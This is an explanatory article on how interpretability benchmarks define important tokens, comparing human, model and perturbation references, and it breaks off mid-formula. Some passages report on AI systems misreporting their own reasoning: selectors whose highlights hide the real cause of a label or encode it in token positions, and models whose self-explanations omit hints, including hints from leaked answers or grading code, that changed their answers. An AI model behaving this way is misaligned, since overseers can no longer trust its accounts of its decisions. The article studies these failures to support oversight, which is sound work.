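# How attribution benchmarks decide which tokens are important, and why the choice matters for oversight

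## What attribution benchmarks compare, and the example used throughout

An attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. If a model labels an email as spam, the method scores every word in the email, and the words that led to the label are supposed to get high scores. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and they build benchmarks to rank them. A benchmark runs several methods on the same model and texts, then compares their scores with some reference for which words mattered. What the ranking means depends largely on where that reference comes from.

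Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "plot" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. Analysts normally score tokens, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they can also score spans, sentences or whole documents. They have to choose the unit before scoring. Software often displays the scores by colouring the text. A highlight is a set of tokens marked as important, and one way to produce it is to keep only the top-scoring tokens. People can also produce highlights, as can a second language model asked to mark up the text.

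Most methods get their scores in one of three ways. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a token inside the model changed very slightly. Attention methods read off the weights with which the model, at some point in its computation, draws information from each token. Perturbation methods remove or alter tokens, run the model again and record the difference. The simplest perturbation method is occlusion, which Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write as a subtraction:

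score of token *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with token *i* blanked out)

Here *x* is the text and *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the label in question. A text of *n* tokens needs *n* + 1 runs of the model.

These procedures can score the same word very differently. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to a classifier built on the language model BERT, using a sentence from a film-review dataset that contained the token "eastwood". A method based on the size of the gradient gave that token the highest score in the sentence. Gradient times input gave it the lowest, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for many partly masked copies of the text. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, ranked it in between. A developer who suspected that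 the classifier associated certain names with good or bad reviews would not know whether this sentence supported or weakened that suspicion.

Some of the disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity (how much the output responds when a token changes) from saliency (the effect of the token that is actually there). A plain gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient times input measures saliency. But most methods are presented as giving their top scores to whatever mattered most to the prediction, and that cannot be true of all four maps, because they are incompatible.

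Models that generate text complicate attribution because they have no single output to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token before "noir" is eligible for a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", the French words the model has just written. If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black", even though the model and the method are the same. In a test on 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question only 25%, so someone who wanted to know the question's influence could easily misread the result. The example below uses a classifier, which avoids this problem because it reads a text and returns one label.

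### Why no answer key exists

To rank attribution methods, a benchmark needs a ground truth, which is the set of tokens it treats as important when it scores a method. For a spam filter, people can easily create the ground truth by reading the emails and labeling them. For an attribution method, the ground truth would be a list of the tokens the model actually used, which nobody has. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to write this list would not need an interpretation.

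Full access to the model does not solve the problem. A developer can inspect every number inside it, but there are very many of them and none are labeled, and the developer usually does not know in advance what odd habit to look for. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists the missing ground truth as one of the field's standing difficulties, because establishing it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

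Dembinsky and colleagues explain why judging whether the highlights look sensible is not a reliable way to evaluate them. The model may be sound or flawed, and so may the explanation, and a viewer who goes by appearances reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations. When a highlight lands somewhere strange, the viewer cannot tell whether the method made a mistake or correctly showed that the model relies on something strange.

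This rests on the distinction between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what people find convincing or would have marked themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. The results read well, but nothing guarantees that they have any bearing on how the model reached its answer. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

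Plausibility is fairly easy to measure, since researchers can ask people. Faithfulness still has no settled formal definition. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most earlier work either defines it informally or equates it with the result of a particular test. The paper proposes a stricter condition, which requires a fixed set of interventions (permitted changes to the input or to the model's internal state) and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within ξ. Faithfulness in this sense depends on the chosen interventions, so scores that correctly predict the effect of deleting a word may be wrong about the effect of replacing it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which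 models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

Without the true list of tokens, benchmark builders use stand-ins. Each stand-in answers a question of its own:

- What would a person mark? DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for the correct answer, and one of their measures is how well a method's highlights overlap with those.
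- What would a model mark? Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking mark the answer and its supporting cues in 2,000 short texts, and kept the tokens that both had chosen.
- What changes the output? The experiments in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) blank out the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how far the probability of the correct next word falls; other researchers edit the text instead of deleting from it.
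- What did we plant? Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens that settle the label into part of the training data, so that they know what a good method should find.

Bastings and colleagues note that earlier evaluations used different stand-ins and recommended different methods. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, keeps a catalogue of evaluation measures that sorts reference datasets by what they can test. A comparison tests fidelity, a near-synonym of faithfulness, if researchers constructed the data in a way that fixes the reason for each label, and plausibility if the reference comes from human judgement. According to the catalogue, both kinds of comparison assume that a model which predicts accurately does so for the intended reason. However, a model can get every label right for a different reason.

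### A review, a rating and a model

The later sections reuse the following example, whose numbers are invented. A sentiment model, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, receives the text "Great cast, dull plot, 3/10" and assigns the label "negative" a probability of 0.95. Someone then runs the model on parts of the same review.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "negative" |
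|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.95 |
| The review without "3/10" | 0.55 |
| The review without "dull" | 0.93 |
| "3/10" alone | 0.94 |
| "dull" alone | 0.60 |

A person asked to mark the word that makes this review negative would mark "dull", but the model mostly uses "3/10". Removing the rating lowers the probability by 0.40, to about 0.5, while removing "dull" lowers it by only 0.02. The rating alone gives almost the same probability as the full review. "Dull" alone gives 0.60, so it has some influence, but it hardly matters when the rating is present.

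Suppose two attribution methods are tested on this review, and one highlights "dull" while the other highlights "3/10". A benchmark that uses the person's mark as ground truth gives the first method full credit and the second none. A benchmark that blanks out the highlighted token and measures the change in the output ranks the second method higher. In the terms defined above, the highlight on "dull" is plausible but unfaithful, while the highlight on "3/10" is faithful but implausible, at least to the person who marked "dull".

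For simplicity, the example treats "3/10" as a single token. A real model would often split it into pieces that mean little separately. As Bastings and colleagues remark, a "3" somewhere in a review doesn't indicate a bad film; the pieces have to appear together and in the right order.

Real sentiment models have behaved in much the same way. Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the finding that classifiers trained on IMDb, a large collection of film reviews, learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". One of the two, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, contains the direct evidence. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a program that searches for small edits that flip a classifier's label, and ran it on a model that classified 95.9% of its test reviews correctly. One of those reviews praised the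 characters, the acting and the comic moments, and ended with "7/10". Changing only that rating, to "4/10", changed the model's label from positive to negative.

Ross and colleagues then checked whether this was a fluke. From 5,000 reviews, they took the 902 whose label the program had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words, and counted which tokens it removed or inserted more often than their frequency would predict. Ratings ranked near the top. The program tended to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" to make a review negative, and "4/10" to make one positive. They conclude that the model "may" ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. The later citation makes a stronger claim, but their caution seems right, because reviews that flip after a tiny edit are where one would expect to find this reliance on ratings.

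Models can easily pick up the habit from the training data. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) also found that ratings in IMDb reviews, whether numbers, letter grades or stars, give away the label. Even rare clues can mislead a model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes experiments that tied actors' names to one sentiment or the other. It reports that names in 1% of the training reviews were enough for the model to misclassify every test review in which the name was tied to the wrong sentiment.

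A rating, unlike an actor's name, is arguably good evidence of what the reviewer thought, and people do treat it as part of the verdict. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, the other paper that Bastings and colleagues cite, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to rewrite reviews so that the sentiment reversed, and changing the rating was one of the eight common kinds of edit. Whether a model is wrong to rely on ratings depends on its job. If its job is to judge what reviewers write about a film, the rating is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being properly connected to the task. The model in the example has little basis for a prediction when a review has no rating, and its test accuracy would not reveal this as long as most of the test reviews had one.

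An overseer is a person, or an AI agent working for one, who checks whether a model behaves acceptably and for acceptable reasons. Faithfulness matters most to overseers, as it does to the model developers Bastings and Filippova discuss, because the model may not work the way a person would expect. Nguyen mentions a more serious case, in which a safety researcher has a harmful output and needs to know which part of the input triggered it. In the film review example, the overseer wants the highlight to fall on "3/10", especially if she had never considered that the model might be using the ratings.

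## Highlights marked by people

One way to get a ground truth for attribution is to ask people which words matter. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation measures they reviewed into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, consisted of comparisons with a reference dataset, though that count includes artificial data as well as human annotations. For highlights, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes agreement with human annotators as a common proxy for plausibility.

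Much of this work uses ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues built by converting seven existing datasets to one format. Its reference highlights are human rationales, meaning text that people marked as the evidence for an answer.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Who marked the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Medical experts |
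| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Crowd workers |
| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 774 | The dataset's authors, later two hired English speakers |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Probably crowd workers |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | Crowd workers |
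| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | Crowd workers |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Crowd workers |

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 explanation datasets and found that some of the highlights were originally collected for a different purpose. MultiRC's highlights, for example, were meant to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer.

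### Enough evidence or all of it

An annotator can mark just enough words to support the answer, or mark all the evidence for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The insult alone is enough to show that the review is negative, but the refusal is also evidence, so a complete highlight includes both. They found that instructions to annotators typically encourage short highlights that are just sufficient.

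DeYoung and colleagues consider four of their datasets (FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI) more or less complete. For the other three, they paid for new, exhaustive highlights on some or all of the test texts. In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the original highlights cover about 7% of a review and the exhaustive ones cover 19%. For Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%. When the benchmark uses the shorter highlights, a method loses points for finding real evidence that they leave out.

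### Scoring the overlap

ERASER measures agreement with people in three ways. Let *H* be the set of tokens that a person marked and *M* the set that a method highlighted. Intersection-over-union (IOU) is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

IOU = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H* ∪ *M*|

ERASER counts a highlight as a match if its IOU with a human one is above 0.5, and then summarises the matches in an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Token F1 skips the threshold and works on the tokens directly:

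precision = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|, recall = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H*|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), is for methods that give every token a score. The curve shows precision and recall at each step as the cut-off for counting a token as highlighted falls. The area is 1 if every token the person marked scores higher than every token the person didn't mark.

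In the film review from the previous section, "Great cast, dull plot, 3/10", the person marks "dull". A method that highlights only "dull" has a precision and recall of 1, so its token F1 is 1. A method that highlights only "3/10", the token the model mostly uses, gets 0 because it misses the person's mark. AUPRC can give this second method partial credit. If the method ranks "dull" second, half of its top two tokens are correct, and its AUPRC (computed as average precision) is 0.5.

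Now suppose the model and the two methods stay the same, but the instructions ask for all the evidence and the person marks both "dull" and "3/10". Both methods then tie, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a token F1 of 0.67. Each has an IOU of exactly 0.5, which fails ERASER's test but passes the version in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023), which accepts 0.5 itself.

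As with a single odd-looking highlight, nobody can tell from real benchmark scores alone whether the methods or the model went wrong. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME with random token scores. On CoS-E, the random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594, better than gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544). The model answered fewer than half of those questions correctly, which might explain the result. But on FEVER, where the model did well (F1 of 0.87), random scores (AUPRC of 0.244) still agreed with people slightly better than attention or gradients did.

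### How instructions shape the marks

The clearest example of highlights marked by people is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset built on a large collection of sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair is a premise, and the second is a hypothesis that either follows from it (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation using those words.

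The rules for highlighting depended on the label. For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis and could not mark any in the premise. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to focus on the non-obvious elements and ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats.

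These rules made sense for Camburu and colleagues, who mainly wanted good written explanations and used the highlighting step to put workers in the right frame of mind and help filter out bad answers. The highlights are less suitable as a ground truth for attribution. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman behind her, and the hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The annotator's explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." It relies on four words, but the rules did not allow the annotator to highlight "child" or "woman". If the reference is "mother" and "daughter", a method that highlights all four words has a precision of 0.5 and a token F1 of 0.67, even though it matches the annotator's reasoning exactly. Researchers still use these highlights as a target. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention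 between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats them as the words that a plausible attention map should emphasise, though only for entailment and contradiction.

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested how instructions affect which words people highlight. Crowd workers received 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, with the correct sentiment and one of seven sets of instructions. Some workers had to mark words that "support" the sentiment, and others had to mark words "critical for predicting" it. One group had to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer, and marked 21% of the words. Another group saw examples with long highlighted phrases and marked 45%.

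They then scored five attribution methods against each set of marks. Integrated gradients came first under two of the instructions and third under the other five. It did best under the removal instruction, with an agreement of 0.47 against 0.42 for plain gradients. With the long-phrase examples, it scored 0.34 against 0.41. The pattern did not hold on CoS-E, where their model was right only 48.5% of the time, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and the model. Still, the wording of the instructions given to crowd workers may partly explain why a researcher finds one method more plausible than another.

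Readers often cannot check this. Chiang and Lee found that none of ERASER's seven datasets documents both the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions. The three datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues collected new highlights document the qualifications but not the instructions, while the other four document the instructions but not the qualifications.

### How far annotators agree

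DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each marked tokens at random, at their usual rate. The correction matters because people leave most tokens unmarked. Two annotators who each mark a random 10% of the tokens will agree on 82% of them, and their kappa will be about 0.

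Annotator agreement in ERASER, measured by kappa, is 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E, 0.71 for Movie Reviews, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better, but only e-SNLI has a large sample, with 9,807 documents. The FEVER figure, the highest, comes from 24 documents, the Movie Reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E figures from about 100 each, and the BoolQ figure from 199. FEVER annotators also choose whole sentences, from documents that average about twelve sentences, which is probably easier to agree on than single words.

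The figures also come from different comparisons. For BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with a majority vote that included that annotator, so the result is likely to be higher than for two people working independently. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked a sample themselves and compared their marks with the existing highlights. Evidence Inference has no figure because only one medical professional marked each document.

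Low agreement can also come from careless work. Chiang and Lee recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at several levels of past approval. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such work. Among those above 95%, the share fell to 1.7%, but some workers at every level still marked only the first word or scattered punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand.

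### Keeping the disagreement

Careful annotators disagree too, and they can give the same label for different reasons. In an example from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), an annotator twice judged a statement contradictory, once because a girl was playing instead of learning and once, when the premise was a picture, because her parents were not in it. Most benchmarks remove such variation by majority vote. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), Muscato, Chen and colleagues studied how keeping this variation affects an evaluation of hate speech detection.

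In two datasets, HateXplain and HateBRXplain, annotators labelled posts and marked tokens in them. HateXplain has 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, and three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not. A "hard" rationale keeps the tokens that a majority of annotators marked. A "soft" rationale gives each token a value based on how many annotators marked it.

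One post in HateXplain attacks immigrants and the people who support them. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive. Only the third marked "idiot", so a majority vote drops the plainest insult in the post. The soft version scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "idiot" gets one third, "illegal" two thirds and "immigration" one.

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers on both labels and human rationales, and used the classifiers' attention weights as highlights. They compared training on hard rationales, soft rationales and intermediate versions, such as one that includes every token anyone had marked. They measured plausibility with two hard metrics, IOU F1 and token F1, and one soft metric, AUPRC, which used the soft rationale as the reference. They also gave the predicted labels a hard score against the majority label and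 a soft score against the full spread of annotators' labels.

On the English data, the ranking of the ten classifiers depended on the metric. One classifier came ninth on IOU F1 (0.141) but fourth on AUPRC (0.745), and another came fifth on IOU F1 but last on AUPRC. Across all ten, the correlation between the two metrics was 0.01. For the labels, the correlation between ordinary F1 and soft F1 was −0.58, so classifiers that were better at predicting the majority label tended to be worse at matching the spread of annotators' opinions. The Portuguese annotators agreed more, and on their data one classifier, trained on hard rationales, came first on all three plausibility metrics.

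The reshuffling suggests that annotator disagreement affects the order, but disagreement may not explain all of it. AUPRC uses a ranking and IOU F1 uses a cut-off, which could change the order even if all annotators agreed. Muscato and colleagues also used a single random seed, and on the English data none of the overall differences between hard and soft metrics was statistically significant. They conclude that softer representations generally do better, which fits the English plausibility results better than the Portuguese ones. Each configuration is a separately trained classifier, so the experiment ranks models along with their attention weights, not several attribution methods applied to one fixed model.

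### Whose judgement counts

If annotators differ in what they mark, a benchmark depends on who the annotators are. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 people in six groups of equal size, defined by age (up to 35, or 38 and over) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Unlike most such studies, theirs let annotators choose their own label for each text before marking the evidence for it. They compared the marks only on texts where all six groups had given the same label (between 152 and 209 per dataset), to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels.

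The groups still marked different words. On the two sentiment datasets, young Black annotators' highlights had the least in common with those of the other groups. Jakobsen and colleagues then extracted highlights from 16 models. On sentiment, the models' highlights agreed better with those of older annotators than younger ones in every ethnic group, except among White annotators on SST-2. The average token F1 was only 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged about 0.05, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average. On the common-sense questions, they found no big differences between groups. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match its highlights.

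Expertise is the usual reason to prefer some annotators over others. A lay reader may not recognise which sentence of a trial report gives the result that matters, and DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals about $13 per document to find it, which took them 31 minutes on average. They expected these annotators to agree with each other, so they did not pay for second opinions. That expectation is reasonable, but their data can't be used to check it. The two hate speech datasets offer a rough comparison. The average IOU between annotators was 0.67 for the Brazilian experts and 0.35 for HateXplain, so a typical pair of HateXplain annotators would not meet ERASER's 0.5 threshold if compared with each other. However, the experts also had an easier choice, with two labels instead of three, so expertise may explain only part of the gap.

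People targeted by hate speech can recognise coded insults that others miss. Suppose one of three annotators belongs to the targeted group and marks an insult that the other two overlook. A majority vote would delete the mark, while a soft rationale, which averages the annotators' marks, would give it a value of one third, the same as a careless click. Muscato and colleagues warn that imposing a single majority view risks silencing the perspectives most needed to identify subtle harm. Averaging alone doesn't solve this, because it weights everyone equally. A benchmark builder who thinks some annotators are better placed to judge has to decide whom to recruit and how much weight to give their marks.

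### Evidence for the answer

Even when researchers choose and instruct annotators well, human highlights record which parts of a text people consider evidence for an answer, usually the correct one. In most datasets, the annotators see that answer first. They do not see the model, and they often mark the text before the model exists. DeYoung and colleagues added separate deletion tests to measure faithfulness.

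The highlights depend only on the text, so a benchmark uses the same ones for every model. Suppose a second sentiment model ignores ratings and judges the example review by "dull". The person's highlight would be an accurate ground truth for this model but not for the original. If a third model mistakenly labelled the review positive because of "Great", the ground truth would still be "dull", and a method that correctly identified "Great" as the cause would score 0.

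Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier was given only the hypothesis of each pair and still predicted the right label 67% of the time, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. The e-SNLI rules require annotators to mark at least one word of the premise for every contradiction. The classifier cannot have used any premise words, so a faithful highlight of its decision on a contradiction could not fully match the human one.

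Agreement with people is easier to interpret when a model selects a few passages and gives only those to a classifier. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, since the classifier receives nothing else, and report only how well the selections match human rationales. One such system reached an IOU F1 of 0.84 on FEVER and 0.05 on BoolQ. The low score is a finding about the model, whose BoolQ classifier received passages that people had mostly not marked.

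## Rationales and labels produced by models

Language models can produce highlights much faster than human annotators can. A classifier can select its evidence before it makes a prediction, a language model can answer first and then name the words it used, and a benchmark builder can have one model highlight the texts used to compare attribution methods for other models. These highlights look alike but relate to the prediction in very different ways.

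### Selecting the evidence first

The systems that DeYoung and colleagues regard as faithful by construction have two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its tokens, and a predictor then assigns the label from those tokens alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the label that such a system gives to a text *x* as

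*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

The selector *m*ₛ outputs 1 for each token it keeps and 0 for each token it drops. The operation ⊙ blanks out the dropped tokens, and *m*ₚ is the predictor. In Lei and colleagues' 2016 version, the selector and predictor learn together by trial and error. In FRESH, a 2020 system, Jain and colleagues trained the selector first and then the predictor.

This arrangement guarantees that the dropped tokens cannot affect the predictor's computation, but the selector still reads the whole review. Suppose the selector classifies the example review, "Great cast, dull plot, 3/10", as negative because of the rating, then passes only "dull" to the predictor. When a review ends in "9/10", it passes "Great" instead. During training, the predictor then receives "dull" only with negative reviews, so it learns to answer "negative" with confidence. The highlight accurately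 shows what the predictor read, but it omits the rating, which decided the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. They assume that "Iran" predicts a negative label even better than "disappointed" does, and that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales. People avoid giving a country as their reason for disliking a film, so training pushes the selector to base its decision on "Iran" but highlight "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the label, but nobody could guess this from the highlight. A benchmark that uses human highlights as its ground truth would give this system a high score.

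The choice of tokens can also encode the label, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation. A selector could keep tokens from the beginning of positive texts and the end of negative ones, or keep commas for one label and full stops for the other. The predictor could then infer the label from this pattern without using the meaning of the words, and the usual training methods don't prevent this.

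To test whether the selections made by real systems could contain such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's label from the positions of the selected tokens, without the tokens themselves. On IMDb reviews, where random guessing is right half the time, the network correctly guessed 69% of the labels from Lei and colleagues' system and 54% of those from FRESH. On news articles in four categories, it guessed 41% and 35%, against 25% for random guessing. On Evidence Inference, the positions contained almost no information about the labels from Lei and colleagues' system. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictor may not use this information even when it is available. Positions can also be informative without any code, for instance if reviewers tend to leave their complaints until the end.

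Two-part systems often make more mistakes than a comparable classifier that reads the full text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison, which draws partly on earlier papers, FRESH made 15% more errors on IMDb and 90% more on SST-2, but no more on MultiRC. A developer who adopts such a system for its explanations may end up with a worse classifier, and the highlights explain the new classifier, not the one she used before.

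Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a method they call predict-select-verify. The predictor labels the full text, the selector looks for tokens that support the label, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label to those tokens alone. They claim only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it includes everything the predictor used. The check is easy to pass. In the example review, the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.94 from "3/10" alone and 0.60 from "dull" alone, so both pass. A selector that favours convincing highlights could present "dull" every time, although removing it from the full review lowers the probability by only 0.02. An overseer would learn more by treating the whole system as one model, changing the rating in the full text and seeing whether the final label changes.

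### Asking the model what it used

Users can ask a large language model which words led to its answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, a 2024 paper, compared highlights produced by such prompting with those from attribution methods such as gradient times input. The prompted highlights were generally less faithful to the model but closer to human highlights, both before and after further training on the task. Even models that did the task poorly could produce highlights that agreed reasonably well with people's. A benchmark based on human highlights would therefore tend to rank prompting above methods that describe the model more accurately.

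*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls language models' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful". A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which favours explanations that fit what the user already believes.

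Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, tested self-explanations by giving models a known reason to change their answers. They recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style test. They then asked each question again with a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor indicates the answer is C. If the model switched to that option, they asked, "What were the reasons behind your choice?" An explanation passed if it mentioned the hint and relied on it to justify the answer. Another language model judged the explanations and agreed with human raters about 93% of the time (kappa 0.84).

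They collected 1,000 switched answers per type of hint for each of two open models, and 50 for each of two commercial ones. The table gives the percentage of explanations that acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 36.1 | 66.3 | 54 | 72 |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 8.6 | 14.1 | 26 | 54 |
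| An answer in the question's metadata | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| An answer inside grading code | 2.8 | 14.4 | 14 | 4 |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, most explanations left out the hint. Asking directly for the "true reason" and for any hint from outside the question had mixed effects. It raised the share of Llama's explanations that mentioned the unauthorised-access hint from 8.6% to 48.3%, but lowered the share of GPT-4o's that mentioned the expert's opinion from 54% to 42%.

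Alon and colleagues also varied the person giving the hint. In cases where Llama switched its answer after the hint, its explanations credited the person 21.2% of the time when it was a Stanford professor and 2.3% of the time when it was a taxi driver giving the same hint. Llama followed the taxi driver less often, but both percentages count only the cases where it switched. So the explanations seem to depend partly on what sounds like a respectable reason, which is a serious weakness if an overseer is looking for influences that nobody would defend.

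This test can catch an explanation that omits an influence, but it can't show that the rest of the explanation is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's output, so some answers may have switched for other reasons. Coincidence is less likely, though, when the answer switches to the option in the hint. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

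For the open models, Alon and colleagues then calculated attribution scores for the question's tokens and added them to the model's attention weights while it wrote its explanation. The share of Llama's explanations that mentioned the hint rose from 36.1% to 47.7% for the expert's opinion, and from 2.8% to 10.7% for the grading code. Most explanations still omitted the hint, but the attribution scores probably contained information about it that the original explanations lacked.

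Part of the problem may come from training. In preference optimisation, developers train a language model towards responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. According to *Truthful or Fabricated?*, this can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model cannot check whether an explanation matches how the language model reached its answer. An explanation written to suit the reward model can score better than an accurate one. The paper proposes also giving the reward model a causal attribution of the answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes training models to prefer explanations that agree with attribution scores, which improved the agreement without making the models less accurate.

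Both projects use attribution methods as the reference for judging what models write about themselves. Other researchers treat what models write as the reference and judge attribution methods against it.

### An answer key from GPT-4o and GPT-5

Pramanik and colleagues did this to test HETA, their attribution method for models that generate text. Each of their 2,000 texts joins part of a story summary to a science passage, followed by a question that the science passage answers. In their example, a character returns to her village after a winter storm, the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. A good attribution method should attribute the answer "leaves" to the science passage and not to the story.

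GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were told to "mark all tokens in the second segment necessary to correctly answer the question", and the ground truth consists of the tokens that both marked. Their marks agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.89, which is higher than any of the human kappas in ERASER. However, two models from the same company, given the same narrow instruction, may well make the same mistakes. We also can't infer anything from their agreement about the four models whose attributions the benchmark scores, which range from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The benchmark uses the same labels for all four. The caption of the results table describes these labels as "human-annotated", although the paper states elsewhere that the two GPT models made them.

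The instruction also rules out the story as important before anyone has examined a model. If the story did influence a model's answer, a faithful attribution method would lose points for showing it, even though an overseer would want to know about such an unexpected influence.

The labels could be wrong about the science passage too. A large model has probably learned where photosynthesis happens and might answer "leaves" without using the passage. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this problem for explanations in general, since a language model can ignore the text it is given and rely on what it learned in training. In that case, the wording of the question might matter most, but the benchmark scores only the two passages. It divides a total of 1 between their tokens, so a method's scores cannot show that the model barely used either passage.

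Pramanik and colleagues call their measure dependent sentence attribution (DSA):

DSA = share of the attribution on labelled tokens − share on the story

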